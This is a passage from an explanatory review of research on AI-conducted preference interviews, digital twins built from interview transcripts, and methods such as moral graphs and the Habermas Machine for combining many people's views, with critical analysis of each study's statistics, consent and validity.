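People's definitions of respect varied a lot. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants used. One person cared only whether characters stayed in their own part of the grid, while three people used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where a network trained on everyone's labels was nearly as accurate as networks trained on one person's.

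Participants labelled the test games after the dialogue, so part of the nine-point gain may come from the dialogue changing the answers that the researchers tested the system on. Several participants said that their idea of respect had changed, and for five of them the system's suggestions prompted the change. For example, the system might ask whether it matters that the blue character clears garbage before taking apples. A participant who hadn't considered this might adopt it as a criterion and label the games accordingly. The reflective system would then predict those labels better than the comparison system, because only the reflective system has a record of the new definition. The researchers could measure this effect by having people label half of the test games before the dialogue.

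### Social media feeds

Popowski and colleagues had 400 people in the US describe a feed they would like. They then randomly assigned half to be interviewed by GPT-5 and half to write a second description, with advice covering the same points as the interview. The interviewer asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, people marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model turned the conversation into a written specification, which people could correct, and used it to filter and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone then rated 20 posts from each of their two feeds.

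One participant wanted to learn about current events in "my community". The interviewer asked which region that meant, and the participant answered northeast Ohio. The specification included local weather, roadworks, new businesses and events, and the participant preferred the resulting feed because of its local focus. This is a very clear case of elicitation, since the participant already knew where they lived and had only left it out.

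Another participant named two sports teams. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement, and the participant chose "factual" and marked it as essential. The participant may always have disliked excitable sports posts, or may have formed that view only when shown the two options. The participant later preferred the factual feed, which fits either explanation.

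Overall, 48% of those interviewed preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Among those who wrote a second description, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the old one, so written advice didn't work as well as the interview. However, people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it. Some who preferred the old feed found the new one repetitive. An interviewer that asks about tone, sources and length will get answers even from people who hardly care, and the resulting feed may exclude posts they would have enjoyed.

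The experiment also gives some evidence that the interview changed people's standards. Everyone wrote their first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds should have been equally good in both groups. Yet people who had not been through an interview had 1.36 times the odds of giving a post in their first feed a higher rating. The interviewed group may have rated it lower because they were comparing it with a better feed. But that wouldn't explain why the other group also seemed to rate their second feed higher than the interviewed group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by having them think about what they wanted.

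This could be the result of reflection or of steering by the interviewer. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions and sometimes pasted them in as answers, and Popowski and colleagues conclude that suggestions shape preferences. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users revise their answers. The session took about 40 minutes, so we don't know whether participants would still have liked their feeds a week later.

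### Tastes in images and films

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked each of them 35 typed questions about the images they liked, how images affected them and their tastes in general. Because the ratings came first, the interview could not have changed the answers used to test it, except possibly for one person who had to repeat some ratings afterwards.

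The researchers trained a neural network on 255 of each person's ratings. A language model used the interview notes and photographs whose ratings an early version of the system had predicted badly to propose features that might explain the errors. An invented example of such a feature is "a quiet place with nobody in it". Another model scored how well each photograph fitted each feature, and the final system combined these scores with the network's prediction.

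On the 45 remaining photographs, the network's predictions were off by 0.561 points on average and the full system's by 0.549. When Abe and colleagues left out the interview but kept the features, the error was 0.552, so the interview reduced the error by only 0.003 points on a five-point scale. They call the interview's role crucial because the system was significantly better than the network only when it had the interview. But this doesn't show that the versions with and without the interview differed reliably.

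The interview may have added so little because the system already had 255 ratings from each person. Blair and colleagues' dialogue, which was accompanied by only four or six examples, made a bigger difference. An interview is probably most useful when someone starts using a product, before there is much evidence of their choices.

More than two weeks later, participants rated the 45 photographs again. Their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the system's predictions did, which Abe and colleagues take as a sign that an AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than their future self can. Random variation in the ratings could also explain this result. Suppose each rating is a person's stable taste plus a random error that differs from day to day. A model that predicted the stable taste perfectly would miss a rating by one such error. A second rating misses by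 the difference between two errors, which is typically √2, or about 1.4, times as large. A model's estimate of a person's taste can therefore be somewhat wrong and still be closer to the first ratings than the person's second ratings are. The plain network, which had no interview data, also came closer to the first ratings than the second ratings did.

After the interview, participants gave nearly 7 out of 7 to the statement that they understood their aesthetic preferences more clearly. They may have learned something that ratings of photographs don't capture, but their confidence is not evidence that the interview made the predictions more accurate.

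*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) shows a similar gap in a much larger sample. About 450 people chose between pairs of films, and another 450 between responses to moral dilemmas, 20 times each. After each choice, some of them saw three statements a model had inferred about them, for example that they love highly emotional films, and could keep or remove each one. For the dilemmas, these corrections raised accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points. For the films, they didn't improve accuracy (−0.7 points, within chance), yet people clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate.

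Another group could change each statement on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love", and their corrections did improve the film predictions by 2.6 points. The form of the correction may therefore affect whether it improves predictions.

### How people want to be asked

All of these systems question everyone in much the same style. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates small tools, such as a trip planner, and marks places where the user might want something different. A mark can be a question, a set of alternatives or an empty slot. Twelve people used the program for three tasks each and responded to 139 of the 330 marks.

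Most of the preferences seem to have formed on the spot. People said that 63% of the preferences they rated had not been on their minds until they saw the mark. When they expressed a preference through a mark, they picked an option the program had displayed 79% of the time.

People reacted differently to these questions. One wanted the program to ask more and be more proactive, while others found the stronger prompts intrusive. One liked having the marks but rarely used them, and another typed requests instead of clicking on the options. Kim and colleagues calculate that differences between people explained 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions were, and differences between tasks 4%. This comparison exaggerates the role of differences between people, because there were 12 people and only three tasks. If the variation across the 36 sessions were completely random, differences between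 people would still explain 31% of it (11/35) on average, and differences between tasks 6% (2/35). None of the differences was statistically significant.

Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. Those who welcomed questions in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third (a correlation of 0.69, p = 0.045). Three participants then used the program for several more days, and all three wanted one personal setting for how it should question them that they could adjust for particular tasks. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that people have fairly stable preferences about how a system should question them.

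People also rated the marks they ignored almost exactly as welcome as the ones they used. Some had looked at the alternatives and decided to keep what they had. A system that learned only from responses might therefore stop asking someone who finds its questions useful.

The right kind of question also depends on how far someone has worked out what they want. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people eight conversations about recommendations and asked how the system should continue. When the user's wishes were vague, most people chose a question about general features, such as what kind of film the user likes. As the wishes became more definite, people increasingly preferred a choice between particular items. These were opinions about invented conversations, so they don't show which questions work best. Switching from features to items could also change the answer,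 as switching from choices to prices did for the Las Vegas gamblers.

### When the interview and the later choice disagree

The accountant's rule closely matched how she sorted old messages, but she sorted them at her desk, soon after she had talked about dinner. Suppose that for the next two weeks the assistant lets every message through and only records what the rule would have done. If it held messages back, she couldn't open them, and her behaviour would appear to confirm the rule.

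Twenty messages arrive after six, and the rule would show her 4 and hold 16. She opens all 4 and 8 of the 16, so the rule matches her behaviour on 12 messages instead of 18. A company that judged the interview by her behaviour would conclude that the interview had failed to capture what she wants.

But neither her answer nor her behaviour is automatically the better guide. She may open a message just because her phone buzzes, without weighing it against her children's company. In the interview she did weigh them, but only in imagination, and she faced no consequences for saying that an angry client could wait. When the client actually writes, she may learn something about her priorities that she couldn't have told an interviewer.

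The assistant could ask her the next morning about each of the eight messages. Suppose she wishes she hadn't opened five of them, and says the other three came from a client in the middle of a tax inspection, whom she had forgotten to mention. The rule needs an exception for that client, but the five regretted messages are no reason to drop it. The assistant would let most of her e-mail through if it learned from all eight, and would hide messages she needs if it dismissed them all as lapses.

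Other explanations call for different evidence, as the table shows.

| Why they might disagree | Evidence for it | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| The interview missed something | She names a case or fact that never came up | Add an exception |
| Habit or temptation | She regrets the choice, and keeps regretting similar ones | Keep the rule, but let her override it |
| The interviewer steered her | She rejects the rule after seeing the questions that led to it, and people whose interviewer asked different questions end up with different rules | Discard the rule and ask again in a more neutral way |
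| Her situation has changed | The disagreements begin at a particular time, such as the tax season | Ask again |
| Ordinary inconsistency | She disagrees with herself as often when she sorts the same messages twice | Leave the rule alone |

Her verdict the next morning can be wrong too. If the assistant shows her the rule she approved, she may want to seem consistent with it and so say she regrets opening a message. To test for this, the assistant could leave the rule out for a random half of the messages and see whether she says she regrets fewer of those. It should also ask about messages she left unopened, because she may wish she had read some of them.

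Asking only about the messages she opened would also bias her answers. If the interviewer asks each time why the message was worth opening, she will spend two weeks thinking of reasons to relax the rule and none to keep it. If it asks whether the message could have waited, she may end up with a stricter rule than she wants.

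## Simulations of individuals built from interview transcripts

A simulation of a person, which researchers often call a *digital twin*, has to answer any question as that person would, while the accountant's assistant only has to predict which e-mails she wants to see. If a long interview captures what someone wants, a model that reads the transcript should also be able to answer questions the interviewer never asked. Park and colleagues tested this with more than a thousand people, and the latest revision of their paper replaces the figures that made the study well known in 2024.

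### How the study worked

After the two-hour interview, the 1,052 participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They also completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. They earned $60 for the first session and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 from the games each time.

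The recruitment firm invited 1,458 people back for the second session, and 72% finished it. People without a high-school diploma made up 2.3% of the final sample, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the results provide little evidence about them.

Park and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate every participant in five ways. One version used only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Another used a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. The other three used the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. The model was never given the person's answer to the question it was predicting. The researchers also checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

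The table gives the share of GSS answers that each method predicted exactly. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Method | Correct answers | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap closed between most common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey simulation | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
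| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey simulation | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing five facts about a person was barely better than assuming they would answer as most people did. The interview and the survey answers each added nine points. Combining them added about three more, so each contained some information the other lacked.

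### Why the same result can look strong or modest

The main result in 2024 was that simulations built from interviews and run on GPT-4o, an older model, reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is *normalised accuracy*, a simulation's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest agreement. On the reduced set of 150 questions, GPT-4o's normalised accuracy is 83%. The revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw accuracy in the main text and normalised accuracy in the supplement.

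For the new interview simulations, the division is 69.4/79.5, or 87%. (Park and colleagues report 88%, because they calculate the ratio for each person before averaging.) The share of the gap closed is

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 / 20.2 = 50%.

Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. Normalised accuracy is measured from zero, although a method with no information about individuals already scores 75% by giving everyone the most common answer. Any method worth using therefore scores between 75% and 100%, and 87% is about halfway. The 50% figure is more informative about whether a simulation captures a particular person, because it excludes the accuracy that comes from knowing what people in general say.

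Even the 50% figure treats retest agreement as the best possible score, but a simulation could score higher. As with the photographs that people rated twice, retest agreement is lowered by wavering on both occasions. If every question had two options and everyone gave the answer they leaned towards with probability *p*, they would agree with themselves with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 79.5% then implies that *p* is about 0.88, so a model that always predicted the answer each person leaned towards would be right 88% of the time. Measured against that score, the interview closes only about a third of the gap. This is just an illustration, because the real questions often have more than two options and people waver more on some than on others, but it shows that a simulation could reach 100% normalised accuracy without having learned everything there was to learn.

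When Park and colleagues compared the simulations with the answers from the second session instead of the first, the combined simulation's lead over the interview simulation shrank from 3.3 points to 2.2. Part of what the survey answers added was probably specific to the day people gave them.

### What the model uses from the transcript

A model can answer a survey question by retrieving something the person said in the interview while talking about another topic. For example, someone asked about their health might say they are too ill to work, which answers a question about employment. The model can also infer an answer. A participant who said they had been on disability benefits for about 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. Other inferences are much looser. The model used one person's remark about being very liberal "in almost all situations" to predict their view of the death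 penalty.

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judge, for each survey question, whether the person had stated or implied the answer. On average, the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and implied it for another 31%. For the remaining questions, the interview simulation was still about five points more accurate than the demographic one, so the model also drew on clues too weak to count as implying an answer.

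The breakdown by type of question is more relevant to preferences than the overall average.

| Type of question | Demographic simulation | Interview simulation | Retest | Answers stated or implied in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 67% | 78% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 79% | 24% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class | 45% | 66% | 76% | 72% |
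| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 85% | 70% |

The interview improved predictions of facts by 15 points and of self-descriptions by 21, but predictions of attitudes by only four or five. Survey answers predicted attitudes slightly better than the interview did, at 69% for political attitudes and 68% for social and moral ones. So the interview's good overall score comes largely from questions about how people live. The score is less informative about their views on what should happen, which are closer to what a study of preferences needs.

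A different interview guide might do better. Park and colleagues' guide covers family, work, health and money at length. The questions about what the person hopes for and what they value most come only at the very end, with just under four minutes for both.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each participant's questions and answers, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, which averaged about 1,300 of the participant's words, kept three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7%, so the participant's own way of speaking contributed little.

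This suggests that the model mostly needs a moderate number of facts about someone. If long stretches of probing helped participants work out what they wanted, little of that work was necessary to predict their survey answers. A 24-minute interview might not work as well, though, because random deletion leaves fragments from every part of the conversation, whereas an interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes would have heard little beyond a life story.

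Park and colleagues compared their interviewer with humans only in the pilot study, which included ten interviews by humans and 25 by the AI. They report that simulations built from both kinds of transcript predicted GSS answers equally well, but give no figures. A sizeable difference could go undetected in samples this small. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of six points, for instance, the margin of error on the comparison would be more than four points, almost half the accuracy that the interview added over demographics in the main study.

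### Choices with money at stake

The interviews did not help the model predict what people did in the economic games. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they could send up to $3 to someone who would receive triple the amount sent and could return some of it. In the others, they chose whether to contribute to a shared pot or cooperate with a partner at some risk to themselves.

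On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview simulation's predictions were off by 0.28 on average, and the demographic simulation's by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Within each game, the interview simulation was only slightly better than the demographic one at predicting who would be more generous (an average correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.04). Participants' first choices correlated with their second at 0.44.

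One reason is that people don't describe this kind of behaviour in an interview. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations stayed close to the model's default behaviour. Given no information about a participant, the model sent half of the money in the trust game. The interview simulations sent 51%, while real participants sent 68%.

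Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's expressed values without showing how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. That would be a serious problem for using a simulation to predict someone's choices. But splitting $5 with a stranger is a strange task for most people, and the participants were not very consistent at it themselves, so there may have been little stable behaviour to predict.

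### Distortions in simulated groups

A set of simulations can be fairly accurate for individuals and still misrepresent the group. The simulations built from interviews gave less varied answers than the participants did, with 84% of the participants' spread on questions with ordered options. They also tied attitudes too closely to ideology, so they underrepresented people with mixed views, such as progressives who support the death penalty. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.43 in the interview simulations and 0.57 in the demographic simulations.

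Adding survey answers to the interview reduced most of these problems further. Across the eight distortions Park and colleagues measured, the combined simulations closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people, but none of the eight disappeared. In the games, the simulations chose more selfishly or profitably than people do, and this tendency did not shrink at all.

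An existing survey of other people may estimate how a group's opinions divide better than simulations of the group's own members. On 132 questions that appeared in the public 2022 GSS, an average of about 7% of that survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' distribution, compared with 12.5% for the interview simulations and 10.6% for the combined ones. The survey predicts individuals poorly, since its most common answer was right for only 56% of them, and existing surveys can't help with a question that no one has asked before. But for estimating what share of Americans favour a policy, it makes sense to look for a survey before building simulations.

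### Tests of other digital twins

Much of the other evidence comes from Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts the accuracy of twins built from these answers at about 72%, or 88% after normalisation. This matches the normalised score for the two-hour interviews, although nobody in Twin-2K-500 was interviewed. A high normalised score therefore doesn't require interviews, but the two studies asked different questions, so their matching scores don't show that questionnaires are as good as interviews.

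In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Brucks and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies on people from this dataset and on their twins. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. This measure is more lenient than counting exact matches. Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other half answers 4. If every twin answers 3, none of them is right, but each is off by only one step on a range of four, so accuracy is 75%. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations between people and their twins, which show whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores. In this example, the correlation can't be calculated because all the twins give the same answer.

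They found that twins with full profiles were barely better than twins with only demographic information. The twins' answers stayed too close to the model's defaults, and they fitted demographic stereotypes better than they fitted the actual people. Accuracy differed between social groups. The answers were also more knowledgeable and rational than those of the people being simulated, and more favourable towards people and technology. An AI company that asked such twins what people hope for from AI would probably get answers that were too optimistic.

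Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for the same problems and got better results, though the interview alone did not remove the stereotyping. The interview simulation matched the person on 69% of questions but matched the demographic simulation on 72%. With survey answers added, it matched the person on 73% and the demographic simulation on 69%.

The two teams' results may differ because they used different tests and different models. Peng and colleagues used new studies, whereas the core GSS questions that Park and colleagues used are closely related to one another and cover many of the same areas of life as the interviews. Park and colleagues accept that rich data helps mainly when it covers the right subject, and that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting how someone exercises.

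*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which analyses the Twin-2K data, also warns that commercial models may have seen the classic tasks during training, and that good results on past studies don't show that twins would work for new subjects or future interventions. Models could also have seen the GSS in training, since its questions and results have been public for decades. The model can't have memorised these participants' private answers, but it may have learned very well how people of a given type tend to answer.

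### What a correct prediction shows

A GSS answer is a stated preference. Participants chose an option for each question in a survey that took most of them about an hour, without a briefing or anyone to argue the other side. A perfect simulation would reproduce all their answers, including careless ones and those they would withdraw after a few minutes' thought. This could be useful, but it would not show that the simulation matched their considered preferences.

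A correct prediction also can't show whether the interview elicited a view or shaped it, because everyone took the survey after the interview. Blair and colleagues' test of definitions of respect used the same order. If an interviewer steered the accountant toward a view and she repeated it in the survey, the simulation built from her transcript would be counted as correct for giving the same answer.

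The second session rules out the possibility that the interview caused many short-lived changes in people's answers. If it had, the interview simulation should have matched people much less well two weeks later, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the demographic simulation. Changes that lasted longer than two weeks would not show up in this comparison.

Park and colleagues divided the questions into three groups, using earlier estimates of how much Americans' real opinions change over two years. The combined simulation's accuracy was 92% of retest agreement on the least stable questions, 87% on the middle group and 91% on the most stable. These results show no sign that the simulations capture firm opinions better than passing ones, which one might expect if rich self-reports revealed people's settled views. However, some people may never have thought about a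 question on which most people's views are stable.

Researchers also can't test how firmly a person holds a view by questioning the simulation again, because the simulation's consistency comes from the model. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations of 200 people twice, 96% of the GSS answers were the same both times, while the people themselves gave the same answer 80% of the time. With the same kind of interview, GPT-4o had repeated its answers only 79% of the time.

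A better test would be to interview people, have them deliberate, and see whether simulations built from the interviews predict their views afterwards. Park and colleagues did not set out to test this, and their participants received no briefing or opposing arguments between the two surveys.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a policy before a deliberative poll. During the poll, 20 supporters and 10 opponents change their minds, which leaves 50 in favour. A simulation that repeated everyone's original answer would match 70 of the 100 final answers, even though it predicted no changes of mind. Another simulation might correctly predict that 20 supporters and 10 opponents will switch, but pick them at random. It would get the final total right but match only about 58 people's answers on average. Researchers would therefore need to check that a simulation matches more people's final answers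 than their original answers do. If they reported only the total, they could mistake a model that predicts how opinion tends to move for one that predicts what each person would conclude.

The five experiments give some evidence of how well simulations predict change, though they used short scenarios rather than deliberation. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, and the researchers varied whether the employee had done it on purpose. The combined simulations overstated the experiments' effects by a median factor of 4.9. They were better at ranking the effects by size (a correlation of 0.92), but with only five experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.99.

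The simulations were poor at predicting which groups would react more strongly. Park and colleagues made 30 comparisons of effects between pairs of groups, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives. Participants showed two clear differences, about as many as chance would produce. The combined simulations showed 12, and participants showed no clear difference in 11 of those cases. A simulated deliberation might similarly overstate how many people would change their minds and misidentify who would.

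Simulations could still help find considered preferences if researchers showed people where their own answers differ from the simulation's. An interview simulation gets about 46 of a typical participant's 150 answers wrong, and the participant would change about 31 of the 150 within two weeks. Researchers could show the participant both answers to each disputed question, in random order and without saying which was theirs, and ask which one they stand by after thinking it over. The participant might sometimes prefer the simulated answer because it fits better with what they said about their life, which would be a form of reflective endorsement. This method would need safeguards, because Hall and colleagues found that people readily defend opinions they never held, and a better fit with someone's life story may only mean a better fit with a stereotype.

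### Consent to being simulated

An interviewee usually knows what she is asked and can decline to answer, but if she agrees to be simulated, others can ask a model of her questions that she will never hear. Even if she refuses to discuss abortion, the model will predict her view from her religion and politics. The prompt that Park and colleagues used requires the model to pick one of the listed options or give a number, so the simulation can't refuse to answer.

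The researchers spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the data would be used to simulate them and that other researchers might get access to it for academic purposes. They replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers have promised that for 25 years they will honour requests to remove data, as far as they can. They have not released the interviews or the simulations publicly.

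This is a careful procedure, but it has to cover uses that nobody could describe at the time. Several team members have since founded or taken a stake in companies that sell simulations. The consent terms restrict these participants' data to academic research, so the companies can't use it. A product built on customer interviews might have much looser terms. A user who spent ten minutes describing her hopes may not realise that a company could keep questioning a model of her for years.

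Withdrawal is also simpler when the transcript is part of a prompt, because deleting the transcript ends the simulation. But Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and answers, which raised accuracy on other participants to 75.2%. Researchers would generally have to retrain such a model without a person's data to remove her influence.

The transcripts also contain information about other people, because the interview guide includes questions about the arrests of family members and friends, a partner's work, and the health of loved ones. A participant can consent for herself, but a brother whose arrest she mentions may not know that it helps a model predict her opinion of the police.

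### Answers that go out of date

Interviews are expensive enough that researchers have a reason to keep using each one for a long time. An answer from an interview simulation costs about 0.3 cents, while an answer from a participant in the second session cost about 12 cents. If we count the $60 for the first session as the cost of building the simulation, the simulation has to replace roughly 530 answers before it saves money. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* leaves the cost of collecting profiles out of its efficiency calculations, which makes digital twins look cheaper than they are for researchers who don't already have profiles.

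Meanwhile, the person keeps changing. The two-week retest captures almost none of this, because few people change their social attitudes in a fortnight. The two-year estimates that Park and colleagues used are more helpful. They give each question a stability score, where 1 means no real change in how people compare with one another. A third of the questions scored below 0.92. If opinions kept changing at the same rate, a score of 0.92 would fall to 0.92⁵, or 0.66, after ten years, and to about 0.35 after 25 years, the period for which the researchers have promised to handle removal requests. This is a rough extrapolation, since opinions may become more stable with age or change suddenly after a divorce or an illness.

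A single outdated fact can also make many inferences wrong. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being at school, and the model infers that they have no supervisor at work. Two years later, the same participant may have a job, a supervisor and different opinions about taxes. Similarly, the accountant may be glad to work until eight once her children leave home, but her simulation would still give answers based on her earlier wish for free evenings.

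Researchers could interview people again each year, or at least ask them a few of the questions that most affect the simulation. They would also have to record which model produced each answer, because changing the model can make people appear to have changed their minds, in simulations as well as in interviews. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy of the interview simulations rose from 65.6% to 69.4%, so many simulated answers must have changed even though the transcripts were the same.

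## Combining many people's answers into a shared statement or rule

A simulation predicts one person's answers, but many decisions need a single answer for a whole group. Suppose the accountant and her four employees share an AI assistant and need one rule for how it handles messages that arrive after six. AI developers face the same problem at a much larger scale when they decide how a model should behave by default. Even if interviews recorded everyone's considered preferences perfectly, someone would still have to combine them, and the choice of method can influence the result as much as an interviewer can.

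Researchers have built three methods that use language models to combine many people's answers. Moral graph elicitation ranks people's values by asking which ones are wiser. The Habermas Machine writes a statement that a group can agree on. Generative social choice picks several statements that together cover a population's views.

### Moral graphs

Only moral graph elicitation begins with an AI interview. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to a difficult message. Each participant chose a message from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a son do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

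Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that someone uses in making choices and that matters to them in itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value. The method has five steps:

1. The interviewer asks what the AI should consider in its reply. If the participant gives a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.
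2. GPT-4 turns the conversation into a *value card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until they are satisfied. The system later merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
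4. If most people say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*.
5. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, scores the values. Each value passes its score along the arrows to the values that people judged wiser.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

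Here is a small invented graph for the context "when someone asks for help with too much work":

Quick relief → Protected evenings → Chosen work

Thirty people agreed with the first arrow and 12 with the second. The table gives the PageRank scores, calculated with the usual damping factor of 0.85.

| Value | What the AI should pay attention to | People who judged it wiser | Score | Score if the second arrow pointed the other way |
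|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick relief | Ways to finish the task sooner | 0 | 18% | 21% |
| Protected evenings | What the person wants free time for | 30 | 34% | 57% |
| Chosen work | What work the person would rather do | 12 | 47% | 21% |

PageRank puts "Chosen work" first, even though "Protected evenings" would win a count of votes, because it passes the support for "Protected evenings" on to "Chosen work". Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations. They hope the method will bring forward values from people with relevant experience, even if few participants have it.

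Sixty participants in the abortion conversations said they had had or considered an abortion, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this card rose to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in a count of votes. This one example is encouraging, but it involves a single card on a single topic, and the card came up in only 22% of those 60 conversations.

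The last column of the table shows the method's weakness. Reversing one arrow moves "Chosen work" from first place to joint last. A larger graph should be more robust, but the real one had only 100 arrows for 85 values, so each value had an average of just 2.4 arrows pointing to or from it.

Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. This is a more demanding question than whether they liked the process, because people answer it after seeing that others judged another value wiser than theirs. But someone can accept the ranking as fair without changing their mind, as voters can when their candidate loses an election.

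### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground in small groups. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with thousands of people in the UK. Participants write instead of answering an interviewer, and never talk to each other:

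1. About five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The *Schulze method* combines the predicted rankings. If one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins. Very similar candidates don't split the vote.
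5. The system repeats this to produce several winning statements. The participants rank these themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose a mediator from each of 75 groups, trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, which made people like them more, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no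 better or worse at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

The critiques helped, with participants preferring the revised statement in about two thirds of cases. In a separate experiment, participants also ranked revised statements above those from a version of the machine that had not seen their critiques, so they weren't just rewarding their own effort.

The process also changed people's opinions, or at least their answers. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question growing by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase in other groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, so the statement seems to increase agreement in a way that reading other people's views alone does not.

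Tessler and colleagues think a good statement of common ground helps people shift their perspective. It may also put pressure on them by showing them what "the group" thinks. The comparison groups saw no such statement, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of the session, so we don't know whether they would have given the same answers a month later.

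Participants' own accounts of whether their views changed are also ambiguous. After 60% of discussions, they said their view had not changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after two thirds of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written themselves. The machine may have put their view into better words than they could find in five minutes, or they may have adopted a new view without noticing.

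### Generative social choice

A single statement suits a group that has to act together, but it can hide the divisions in a large population. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a slate of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the slate satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*.

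Suppose a slate of five statements has to represent 100 people, so each statement represents 20 of them. The slate fails the condition if there are at least 20 people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but who are each represented by a statement they rate below that level.

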